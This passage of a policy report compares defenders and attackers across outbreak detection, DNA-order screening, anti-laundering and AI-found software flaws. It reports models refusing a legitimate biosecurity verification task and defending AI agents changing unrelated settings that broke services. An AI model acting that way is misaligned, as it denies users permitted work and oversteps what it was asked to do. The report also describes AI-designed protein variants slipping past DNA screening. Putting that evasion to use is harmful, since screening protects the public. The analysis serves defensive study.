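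A new disease is harder to detect because there are no past cases to learn from. Homburg, Danoe and colleagues (2025), in *AI-driven early infectious disease detection in Dutch primary care*, tested a system that groups unusual notes by family doctors without using diagnoses. In records from January and February 2020, mostly before the Netherlands confirmed its first COVID-19 case, it picked out eight consultations that mentioned cough, headache and a metallic taste. But it also found 31 other clusters in the same period, and the researchers knew which one to look for. A health official at the time would have had little idea which of the 32 mattered.

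When the researchers inserted 30 invented cases of West Nile virus, the system flagged 29 of them and put 27 into a single cluster with six real consultations. It found no clusters in July 2022, when there was no known outbreak, but one month is weak evidence about how many false alarms it would raise over several years.

False alarms are a serious problem in any search for something rare. *Integrated Deep Learning Surveillance of Unknown Pathogens with Pandemic Potential* describes a model that reads radiology reports to find pneumonia of unknown cause. It caught 89.8% of these cases and cleared 97.0% of the others. If 10 out of 10,000 pneumonia patients had a new disease, a model with those rates would flag about 9 of them, along with about 300 patients who had something else. Someone would then have to look for links between the flagged patients, such as a shared workplace.

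Familiar seasonal diseases are easier, and there is evidence from live use. *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* describes a system that monitored flu-like illness and hospital admissions in all 50 US states during the 2024–25 season. It detected 98% of outbreak onsets, on average about five weeks ahead, and more than 82% of its alerts were correct.

#### Tracing infections inside a hospital

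Hospitals also need to know how an infection is spreading. *Whole-genome sequencing* reads a bacterium's full genetic code, so a laboratory can tell whether two patients carry nearly the same strain, but not how it got from one to the other. Sundermann, Chen and colleagues tested an AI tool that searches hospital records for procedures, staff and wards shared by infected patients but not by most other patients (*Artificial intelligence enhances genomic surveillance in healthcare outbreak investigations*, 2026).

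The researchers ran the tool on 172 outbreaks at a hospital in Pittsburgh. Human investigators had found a likely route for 292 patients, and the tool's route matched theirs for 223 of them, or 76%. It also suggested routes for 18 patients for whom the investigators had found none. In one outbreak, five patients with the same strain had stayed on different wards, but one member of staff had cared for all of them. These routes are plausible but unproven, and the researchers ran the tool after the outbreaks were over. The tool supports a sequencing program that the hospital's laboratory has run in real time for over four years, according to *Methods for cost-efficient, whole genome sequencing surveillance for enhanced detection of outbreaks*.

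#### What an attacker could do with the model or the records

An attacker who has only the model has no records to search, and public data is a poor substitute. Google tried to track influenza from people's internet searches. Goncalves and colleagues recount that the results were promising at first, but changes in the underlying data later produced false signals and the project ended. Even an attacker who had the records would gain little from knowing that salmonella is spreading in Oakland. The fourth condition is that the skill is of little use to attackers, and outbreak detection meets it better than code review or even intrusion detection does.

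Criminals can use stolen patient records for blackmail or fraud, and a patient can't change their medical history the way a hospital can change a stolen password. AI can make these records more revealing. A model that predicts syphilis before a doctor has recorded it can make the same prediction for a thief, or for an employer who shouldn't have the file.

#### When some of the records are missing

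Of the 69 patients whose transmission routes the Pittsburgh tool missed, 27 had probably caught their infection at another facility, which the hospital's data didn't cover. Excluding those patients raises the tool's agreement with the investigators from 76% to 84%. Missing data also hurts training. Goncalves and colleagues got no earlier warning of mumps or rubella outbreaks, which they attribute to having only 174 mumps cases and 324 rubella cases to learn from.

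Detection depends on links between patients, so it can get worse faster than the data shrinks. If the shared data covers a random half of a region's patients, it includes about half of the cases but only a quarter of the linked pairs. At 80% coverage, it includes 64% of the pairs. The real loss is usually smaller because linked patients often attend the same hospital. It is greatest for infections that move between hospitals, which each hospital is also least likely to notice by itself.

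In some cities, researchers have searched patient data from multiple hospitals. *Pathogen genomics in healthcare* describes a 15-month study of eight hospitals in Melbourne, where sequencing 2,275 samples uncovered many previously unrecognized transmissions. *Recent Progress in the Application of Natural Language Processing* describes how researchers used data from more than 28 million emergency visits in New York City to test a system for spotting new syndromes. Neither paper compares the results with what each hospital could have found alone, so neither measures the benefit of pooling data.

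### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories routinely buy made-to-order DNA to develop vaccines, tests and drugs. Many of the companies that make it screen their orders because someone could also use it to build a dangerous pathogen. IFP's policy guide *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) points out that an order contains information about who the customer is and what they want. The provider, the company that receives the order, has both.

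Screening software compares the ordered sequence with a database of known sequences and flags it if the best match is a *sequence of concern*, such as part of a regulated virus. This works well for ordinary cases. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* describes a blinded test by NIST in which every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly.

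AI can undermine this method by designing proteins whose sequences differ from those in the database. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested screening tools on such designs. According to heise online's *Study*, they used open-source AI to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems. The systems couldn't detect the variants reliably.

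The researchers worked with the tools' developers on patches, which they deployed before publishing the results. GlobalSpec, a trade publication, reports that the patched tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. Nobody made the proteins in this test, so it isn't known how many of the variants would work. In a follow-up from July 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, two of the four patched tools also performed well on short pieces of redesigned sequences, and upgrades improved the other two. The follow-up still calls for new screening methods that can keep pace with AI design.

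Designing a protein with AI requires no privileged data because the tools are open source, but screening a DNA order requires access to the order. The provider has that access before it makes the DNA, so any improvement to its screening software applies to every later order. This advantage depends on the provider screening its orders.

#### Checking the customer

Checking who placed a DNA order costs more than checking the sequence. In *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could do the routine part of checking customers. They gave five models the profiles of 41 real researchers, each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. The models checked each researcher's employer, email address and publications, and whether the person or institution was under sanctions.

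The best model was correct in 90.2% of checks, compared with 89.0% for two human experts. A check cost $1.18 with the model, including the time for a person to review its report, and $14.04 without it. The human experts were coauthors of the study, and one of them works on screening software. The test also used too few profiles to reliably detect a difference smaller than roughly 10 percentage points. A better test would probably still show a saving, because the difference in cost is so large, but it might not show the same accuracy. In a small separate test with an invented customer, eight of ten model setups accepted a false claim about the customer's institution.

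Acelas and colleagues also had to exclude several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because the models often refused the task on biosecurity grounds. Commercial models similarly refused to analyze the commands of Hugging Face's attacker.

Apart from the order, these checks use public information, so the provider's privileged data helps less here than in sequence screening. A dishonest customer knows more about themselves than the model can look up. Acelas and colleagues also expect longer reviews or more suspicion for honest customers who leave few public traces, such as students, employees of new companies and researchers at institutions with a small web presence.

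#### Two hundred partial views

IFP counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that make gene-length DNA, about a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States. Each sees only its own orders, so it can't normally tell what a customer has bought from its competitors or whether one of them has already turned the customer away.

Partial screening therefore protects the public much less than one might expect. IFP modeled a bad actor's choices and found that raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% makes almost no difference. The benefit grows quickly once coverage passes 50–60%, and IFP proposes a target of 80%. Part of the benefit comes from deterrence, because a buyer who can't tell which companies screen takes a risk with every order. IFP campaigns for mandatory screening, and its thresholds depend on assumptions about how a bad actor would behave, so the general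 pattern is more convincing than the exact percentages.

DNA providers also have little to gain from screening orders. Patients and banks have a direct interest in detecting disease and fraud, but a DNA provider pays for screening while the benefit goes to the public. IFP argues that this makes voluntary screening inadequate, since companies that screen take on a cost that their competitors avoid. According to Acelas and colleagues, no jurisdiction explicitly required providers to screen their customers as of July 2026, although a proposed European law would introduce such checks.

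### Following money between banks

Money launderers try to hide where money came from by moving it through many accounts. Suppose the money passes through five accounts, each at one of eight equally large banks chosen at random. The chance that one bank holds all five is (1/8)^4, or about 1 in 4,000. Most of the banks involved will see money arrive and leave, which is normal for an account. The operator of the payment system that connects the banks can follow the whole chain, but it knows much less about each customer.

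Project Hertha, run by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, and the Bank of England, compared banks' view of payment data with a payment operator's. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*, published in June 2025, describes a simulated economy with 1.8 million accounts, 308 million transactions and 2,000 laundering schemes. The simulated banks could see everything about their own customers, including cash and other payments outside the system. The payment operator saw only the time, amount and purpose of each transfer and coded identifiers for the two accounts. The banks and the operator used the same kind of machine-learning model and flagged the same share of accounts.

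| Share of illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's risk scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of scheme in the training data | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All schemes | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The banks, which had detailed data on their own customers, did slightly better alone than the payment system, which had limited data on everyone. Together they found 12% more illicit accounts than the banks found alone, and 26% more in new types of scheme. The payment system's data helped most with complex schemes that used many accounts at different banks.

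A gain of 12% is modest compared with that of an earlier BIS project, Aurora, which reported three times the detection accuracy and 80% fewer false alarms. But Aurora compared newer methods run on pooled data with fixed rules used by banks working separately, so its result combines the benefits of better software and more data. Hertha better shows what the extra data adds, because the banks used machine learning both with and without it.

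The benefit of system-wide data may grow as models improve. With a more advanced model, the payment system's average precision on new schemes rose from 0.10 to 0.23. It overtook the banks, which scored 0.19 with the same model. *Average precision* runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more illicit accounts and flags fewer innocent ones.

Confirmed past cases were an even more important privileged input. Models trained on known laundering accounts found 39% of illicit accounts in the payment system's data. Models that only detected unusual behavior found 6%, and more than 90% of the accounts they flagged were innocent. Banks investigate suspicions and learn which were justified, so the payment operator needs their feedback as well as the transactions.

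False alarms remained common even for the better models. When the payment system flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of them were legitimate. When it flagged enough accounts to find about half of the illicit ones, 73% of the flagged accounts belonged to innocent customers. Each of those customers might face questions or a blocked payment.

All of these figures come from simulated data, in which the models had to recognize laundering schemes that experts had designed. The data contained no business accounts. The figures are useful for comparing one view with another, but not for predicting how much crime a real system would catch.

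Launderers could test their transfers against a detection model, as intruders can with detection software. They could practice on simulated data sets that researchers publish to help others improve detection, but they would still lack the banks' customer histories and case files. A fraudster with stolen payment data could do more harm, because the data shows who has money, whom they normally pay and when a fake invoice would seem least surprising.

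### The price of pooling

Defenders can detect more when they combine their data, but the combined data also reveals more about people who have done nothing wrong. For example, a bank knows that a customer pays a clinic, and the clinic knows why, so anyone who could see both sets of records would know more about the customer than the bank or the clinic does now.

Pooling also creates a larger target. In a made-up example, eight hospitals each hold a million records, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing them all to a thief. The expected loss is 80,000 records a year. If the hospitals also copy everything into a shared database with the same 1% risk, the expected loss doubles to 160,000, because they still keep their own copies. The shared database's risk probably wouldn't stay at 1%, since a thief would work harder for eight million records than for one million, although a central database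 might also have better security than a small hospital. When ASPR (2022), the US health department's preparedness office, collected comments on DNA screening, one respondent similarly warned that a central database of sequences would be a "huge security problem" because an adversary could use it for industrial espionage and to learn about countermeasures.

Defenders can get some of the benefit of combined data without putting it all in one place. In Project Hertha, the banks received risk scores instead of each other's records, and the payment operator worked without names. *More Than Just A, T, C, and G* describes SecureDNA, a DNA screening system that converts sequences into coded form before checking them, so its operators can't see what a customer has ordered. The coding is also meant to reassure companies worried about their intellectual property.

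Hospitals could share a trained model without sharing their patient notes. Homburg and colleagues trained their system on records from the northern Netherlands, and it also found a surge of respiratory illness among young children in the east and south. But sharing a model doesn't help anyone notice that two patients in different hospitals have the same infection, because that requires combining some information about both patients.

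Removing names from the data offers limited protection, because defenders eventually have to act on what they find. A bank has to know whose account to investigate, and a hospital may have to identify an infected patient. Sundermann and colleagues replaced patients' names with codes but kept files that could reverse the process, so that infection-control staff could identify patients when necessary. Anyone who holds such files also becomes a target.

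Pooling data adds less risk when the combined data already exists. A payment operator already stores every transfer in its system, so running a detection model there exposes little additional data. A new national database of doctors' notes or DNA orders would create a new risk, and its builders would need much stronger evidence of a benefit than a 12% improvement in a simulation.

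## From finding a problem to fixing it

A defender with the source code, the logs and the best available model can still be open to attack until somebody fixes the system. The right to change the system is a form of privileged access that attackers lack until they break in. But often one organization can change a program and another controls the machine it runs on, and each also needs the time, skill and money to act.

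### One flaw, five organizations

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. One entry is a high-severity flaw in nginx, a widely used web server. If someone asked the server to copy or move a file and gave too short a destination, it could write beyond its allocated memory. If the hospital's portal runs on nginx, five organizations would typically handle a flaw like this before the hospital is safe from it.

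Anthropic needs no permission to search public code, but it can't change the official version of nginx, so it can only report what it finds. It normally passes a finding first to one of six security firms it has hired. The firm reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the program's maintainers.

The maintainers then decide whether they agree. They know how people use the program and which kinds of misuse it is supposed to withstand, and much of this isn't in the code. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. The reviewers Anthropic hired had agreed with Claude far more often, so their agreement was a poor predictor of the maintainers' judgment.

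Only the maintainers can change the official program. A model can draft the repair, but the maintainers have to check that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. The maintainers then release a new version, which attackers can also study.

The portal's vendor has to build the new nginx into its product, test it and send it to customers. Finally, the hospital tries the update on a copy of the portal, finds a time when an outage would do little harm, and installs it.

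The hospital's privileged inputs don't speed up any step before the last two. They could help it avoid the flaw in the meantime, because the flaw affects only servers with a particular setting and the hospital can read its own configuration. But the hospital has to know about the flaw first, and by convention finders keep the details secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. So the hospital may hear nothing until the fix is out.

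### The backlog

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. The share has risen slowly since. The May count comes from Coopersmith's (2026) post to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the later figures come from the dashboard itself.

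| Flaws in open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

The share of candidates fixed makes the maintainers look slower than they are, because they had never heard of most of the flaws. By November, the security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94% of them. Another 3,225 had gone straight to maintainers without that review. About 28,000 had yet to be reviewed or sent to maintainers. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the whole process.

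Maintainers are a second bottleneck. Between May and November, Anthropic sent them about 3,500 more reports and learned of about 530 more patches. At that pace, patching everything already reported would take nearly four years.

In May, Anthropic offered three explanations: many reports were still within the 90-day period, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who do this work were already overloaded. The first explanation is now weaker, because even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, about 60% of the flaws reported by then would still have no known patch more than five months later. Some of these flaws won't need a patch, however, because more than two-thirds of the May reports were sent without review, and a maintainer may decide that a report describes no real danger.

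The number of patches is also in dispute. Anthropic publishes a ledger meant to let outsiders check its claims, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 entries there marked as fixed. That number rose by just 15 in two months, which VulnCheck, a seller of vulnerability data, argues is a sign that repairs have stalled. But the dashboard's count rose from 421 to 629 over the same period. The ledger may be out of date, because Garrity, who wrote both of VulnCheck's analyses, had found in September that Anthropic updated it rarely and in bulk. By either count, at least 87% of the reported flaws have no known patch.

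A long queue causes problems even if nobody attacks. The ledger lists more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, and at least 18 flaws already had a patch when Anthropic reported them. Some duplicates may be repeats of Anthropic's own findings, but others are probably flaws that somebody else found first, and that person could be a criminal. There is little sign so far that criminals are finding these flaws first, since VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 publicly cataloged flaws it credits to Anthropic.

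#### Repairs by the code's owner

Companies seem to repair their own code much faster than open-source maintainers do. Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, its code-scanning product, had used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By about the same date, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies having authority over their code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process.

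This comparison is rough because Anthropic was promoting the product and didn't report how many flaws the customers had found or how serious they were. Authority is also only part of the explanation. Firefox is open source, but Mozilla employs developers to maintain it, and they found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version while testing Mythos Preview. A project with paid staff and the authority to change its code can evidently keep up with a strong model, at least for a while.

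#### Installing the patch

A patch doesn't protect a system until someone installs it. The best current figures on this delay come from the telecommunications company Verizon, which studies data breaches each year. CyberScoop reports that Verizon examined how more than 13,000 organizations handled flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to use. In 2025, the organizations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. That median presumably covers only completed fixes, so the typical flaw stayed open for longer.

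These flaws most warrant a quick repair because attackers are already using them. A newly found flaw that nobody has exploited yet would probably take longer to get fixed.

AI didn't cause this slowdown. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that Verizon's data predates the surge in attackers' use of AI to look for flaws. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the slowdown to a heavier workload, since the median organization had about 50% more of these critical flaws to deal with than the year before. AI will add to that load. In May, Palo Alto Networks, a security company, issued a release with more than five times its usual number of patches. Customers can install many patches in one update, so the work doesn't grow fivefold, but each additional change could break something.

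### Defenders who can't use what they have

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* divides organizations by how they respond to risk. "Leading-edge" organizations take the risk of attack seriously and can change their defenses quickly. "Trailing-edge" organizations rely on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches. The paper cites a 2025 UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

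Neglecting security has often been a reasonable bet, according to the paper, because there were far more weak targets than skilled criminals. In a made-up example, a small clinic would pay a $30,000 ransom and an attack has a 10% chance of success, so a criminal can expect $3,000. If the attack takes $5,000 worth of an expert's time, the clinic is safe despite its poor defenses. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the clinic becomes worth attacking, although nothing about it has changed. The clinic also has too little reason to prepare, because its patients bear much of the harm if their records leak.

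The paper draws on a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe of what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. At low levels of investment, the extra effort favors attackers, because the defender probably hasn't found the flaw an attacker finds. At high levels it favors defenders, because an unchanging system has a finite number of flaws and the defender can eventually find nearly all of them. A clinic that never increases its effort doesn't reach the second stage, whatever privileged data it has. This account of the incentives is convincing, but it remains a prediction and doesn't measure how many more attacks small organizations have suffered because of AI.

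Volunteer maintainers have the authority to repair their code but often lack the time. Several asked Anthropic to slow down its reports so they could design patches. Maintainers also receive many reports from other people's AI tools, as Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes. The Center for Internet Security describes backlogs that forced curl and a program run by the company HackerOne to stop paying outsiders for reports.

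Better reports help somewhat. In October, Anthropic began offering free scans to open-source projects whose maintainers agree to check the results themselves. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), professional testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version and judged only one invalid, though 11 were duplicates. An engineer at OpenSSL said a report with a working exploit is quick to verify. But Anthropic intends the service for teams that can already keep up with their serious reports, so the projects with the longest backlogs benefit least.

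Unlike the volunteers, hospitals have staff and budgets, but they often lack authority over the software. Suppose a hospital's scanner runs on an old operating system that only the manufacturer may change. The hospital can read the scanner's network traffic and see that somebody is probing it, but it can't install an ordinary update. It may also have no spare scanner to use during a repair. Delays like these may help explain the 471-day average that Dawn Song cited for hospitals.

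The operator of an old industrial plant can be in an even worse position. For example, a water company's pumps may depend on a controller whose manufacturer has closed. The company has the controller and years of records on site, and an AI model might find a flaw in the controller within hours. But nobody is left to write an official patch, and installing even a homemade one might require stopping the pumps.

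Anyone who buys closed software has a milder version of this problem. The hospital could have an AI agent find a flaw in the binary of its patients' phone app, but it can't rebuild the app without the source code, so it has to persuade the vendor to fix the flaw. Outside help is also limited, because Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers the company's own searches of closed software only where it has authorization.

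These defenders can still change the flawed program's settings and limit what can reach it. The hospital can switch off a feature, put the scanner on a separate network or block unusual requests before they reach the portal. Anthropic recommends measures such as safer default settings, two-factor authentication and thorough logging because they help even when a patch arrives late. These measures usually cost less than repairing software, but the UK survey suggests that many businesses neglect them.

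### Repairs that break the service

*Cybersecurity AI*, the October 2025 study of attack/defense contests mentioned earlier, comes close to testing what happens when a defender has full authority, no vendor to wait for and an AI agent ready to start. It covers 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for practicing security skills. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical Linux machines with security flaws, and each team had one AI agent for defense and one for attack. The defending agent had the administrator's password to its machine, while the attacking agent had only the network address of its target.

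Of the 46 teams, 25 (54%) patched at least one flaw, while 13 (28%) broke into the other machine. This statistically significant difference makes defense look much easier, but the tasks are uneven because a team that patches one flaw may leave another open.

The advantage disappeared under stricter definitions of success. Only 11 teams (24%) patched a flaw and kept their services fully available, and 7 (15%) did both and had no intruder. Neither figure differs significantly from the share of teams that broke in (28%).

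Fourteen of the 25 teams that patched something also had an interruption in service. A hospital wouldn't consider its portal successfully defended if patients couldn't open it. The defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and people had to redirect them. The agents had all the access they needed, but they didn't understand the system well enough to change it safely.

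The study is too small to establish that attack and defense are equally hard. In the comparison that requires services to stay up, the results are compatible with a range from a 14-point lead for defense to a 22-point lead for attack. Some authors work for the company that makes the software the agents ran on, and the paper recommends that defenders adopt similar tools. The short matches left attackers little time for multi-step attacks, and defenders had none of the waiting that takes up most of the time in real repairs.

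Both sides used Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, and models have since become far better at attack. Carlini and colleagues had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, try to turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. The researchers think the same general improvements also make models better at patching, but they don't give a comparable figure.

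The tests by Kassianik and colleagues used newer models for both attack and defense, but their defenders searched old logs and had no running service to protect. In a repeat of the contest with current models, attackers would probably break in more often within the 15 minutes and defenders would probably patch more flaws. It is harder to guess whether defenders would break fewer services, because that depends on knowing what each machine is for as well as on skill with code.

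## Whether the order of access matters less

A defender who needs months to repair what a model finds has good reason to want the model before attackers get it. But if the model works much better with data that only the defender has, a developer might be able to give it to both sides at once without doing much harm. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The capability gives defenders a structural advantage.
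2. The advantage is so large that attackers gain little from the model, even if they use it first.
3. Developers can release the capability without releasing other skills that help attackers.
4. Defenders lose something while a developer holds the capability back.

If all four are true, developers should release the capability to everyone at once, because waiting would hurt defenders and protect nobody.

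Defenders clearly have a structural advantage when a model searches patient records for outbreaks, and they mostly have one when it reads a network's logs. With code review, the owner may have no advantage or a substantial one, depending on the program, so code review is the best test of whether a partial advantage makes the order of access unimportant.

### What a head start is worth

When a defender has private source code, an attacker can expect to find K ln(1 + A/(λD)) flaws, by the earlier formula. Using the formula to compare orders of access is again this report's own illustration, and the inputs are invented.

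As before, K = 10 and the defender has done D = 10,000 hours of testing. AI multiplies the attacker's effort by 100, from 2,000 hours to A = 200,000. D stays at 10,000 if the attacker gets the AI first, but rises to 1,000,000 if the defender gets it first and makes the same hundredfold gain before the attacker starts.

| Source penalty (λ) | Attacker first: flaws found | Attacker first: chance of at least one | Defender first: flaws found | Defender first: chance of at least one |
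|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.4 | Over 99% | 1.8 | 84% |
| 5 | 16.1 | Over 99% | 0.4 | 32% |
| 13 | 9.3 | Over 99% | 0.2 | 14% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 84% | 0.02 | 2% |

When the code is public (λ = 1), going first saves the defender from 28.6 flaws. That number falls to 15.7 at λ = 5 and 1.8 at λ = 100. So a moderate source advantage roughly halves the benefit of going first, and only a very large one nearly removes it. The highest estimate of λ from David and Gervais's experiment was 13.

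This counts every flaw, but an attacker may need only one. At λ = 5, an attacker who goes first is almost certain to find a flaw even if the code is private. If the code is public but the defender goes first, the attacker still has an 84% chance of finding one. The chance falls to 32% only when the code is private and the defender also goes first. By this measure, private code makes a head start more valuable, because neither protection lowers the attacker's chance much without the other.

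The order of access would stop mattering only if the penalty λ were in the thousands. Even at λ = 1,000, an attacker who goes first has an 18% chance of finding a flaw. A penalty that large is realistic only for tasks that are nearly impossible without the input, such as searching a hospital's logins from last night. Attackers therefore gain little from going first in log analysis but can gain a lot in code review.

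A short head start helps less than readers might infer from the table. If the defender has reached only 100,000 hours when the attacker starts, the attacker finds 3.4 flaws at λ = 5 instead of 16.1, but still has a 97% chance of finding at least one. In Anderson's extreme example of a program with a million equally rare flaws, the attacker finds about 40 at λ = 5 regardless of who starts first.

Defenders' head starts may be short in practice. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones. They also note that OpenAI released a model with similar scores on cybersecurity benchmarks within weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement. Finders conventionally wait 90 days before they publish a flaw, so a vendor that learned of one at the start of a three-month head start could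 still be working on the patch when it ended.

Early access helps defenders only if they use it. If a developer releases a model to everyone at once, a hospital that scans and repairs its portal that week may finish before most attackers begin. But a clinic that never runs the model still leaves attackers to use it on the clinic's systems first, even if the developer offered the clinic access a year early.

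### Skills that arrive together

The main objection to simultaneous release is that developers mostly release general models, which have both skills that need source code and skills that don't. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview a general-purpose model and attributes its hacking ability to its strength in coding and reasoning. Attackers could also use the skills that need source code on nginx and other software whose code is public.

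Developers have some influence over which skills a model learns in training. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs, but Falls Short* reports that Anthropic avoided training Claude Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. In the company's own test, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities at close to the rate of Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview, but was well behind at turning them into exploits. This kind of training may keep a model from writing good exploits, but the model can still find flaws in public code.

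Most of the separation comes from safeguards, which make a model refuse certain requests or block them before it answers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. When Anthropic switched off the safeguards on Opus 5.5, a different public model, it rediscovered 81% of known flaws in a company benchmark, compared with 78% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. These figures suggest that the main advantage vetted users have is a model that refuses fewer requests.

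Some of the safeguards depend on what the user gives the model. Anthropic let anyone use Opus 5 to search source code for vulnerabilities, but blocked binary scanning, penetration testing and exploit writing. This mostly limits public access to the skill that favors owners, since whoever has the source code of a private program is usually its owner. But a stranger can still search the public source code of nginx for vulnerabilities, and a hospital that has only the binary of its vendor's phone app needs special permission to check it.

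Safeguards precise enough to avoid such mistakes are hard to build. On June 2, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for the general release of Mythos-level capabilities, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A week later it announced the public release of Fable 5, which passes some high-risk requests to an older model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Fable 5's safeguards were evidently broad, because Anthropic expected those on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often. Attackers who use an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

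*Asymmetry by Design* recommends restricting a model according to its highest score on a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs from 0 (no cybersecurity skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). If a model scored 2 in one area and 5 in another, the developer would restrict it as a 5. This caution is sensible when attackers would get access to all of the model's skills, but it can delay the release of a harmless skill because of a dangerous one.

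Specialized models avoid the problem. The system that Goncalves and colleagues trained to predict diagnoses can't write exploits, so a health department could share it widely without helping hackers. The premise that developers can release one skill without the others therefore holds for some specialized models, but for general models it depends on how reliable the safeguards are.

### What developers do now

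*Asymmetry by Design* describes three approaches to releasing AI capabilities. Developers can *promote access* to lower-risk capabilities by making them public and helping defenders adopt them. They can *manage access* to medium-risk ones by giving more capable tools to users who pass stricter checks. They can *deny by default*, reserving the highest-risk capabilities for a few selected defenders.

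Project Glasswing began close to the restrictive end. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of launch partners, mostly large technology companies, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Starting with such organizations makes sense when few can have access, because a fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it.

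OpenAI gave access to more people than Anthropic did from the start. In February it launched Trusted Access for Cyber with automated identity checks for individuals, and offered more permissive models to a limited set of organizations. In April it announced plans to include thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to the news site TestingCatalog. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release widely, while OpenAI saw similar risks but wanted to make its tools more widely available for defense and keep malicious users out.

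The two systems have since become more alike. In August, OpenAI divided access under its Daybreak program into two levels, Blue and Red. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels and began moving Glasswing members to the highest one. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and on OpenAI's announcements.

| Vetting | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reviewing code, patching known flaws, sorting security alerts | Secure code review |
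| Basic | *Defense Access:* incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | *Daybreak Blue:* finding flaws, incident response, malware analysis |
| Stricter | *Red Team Access:* authorized penetration testing and exploit development | *Daybreak Red:* vulnerability research, exploit validation, authorized security testing |
| Strictest | *Specialized Access:* authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | No separate level |

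OpenAI applied similar limits to GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk under the company's own framework. It had delayed the release in August after safety tests revealed the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). At release, users could have Astra review code for security but not create exploits, Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported. OpenAI planned to let trusted Daybreak users do more later.

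*OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most security tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. Only some Daybreak Red customers received GPT-6 Cyber at first. If the claim is right, those customers got a more capable model as well as fewer refusals, unlike in Anthropic's case.

Both companies therefore already give everyone some capabilities that depend on privileged inputs, and stage access to most of the others. Anyone can ask these models to review private code, and Anthropic also lets anyone use its models to sort alerts. Incident response is an exception, because both companies offer the full capability only after vetting, even though the argument for simultaneous release is strong when normally only the victim has the full evidence of an intrusion. Hugging Face ran into the safeguards in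 July. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which is almost as long as the intruder spent inside Hugging Face, so a hospital, for example, would need to apply before an attack.

#### What vetting unlocks

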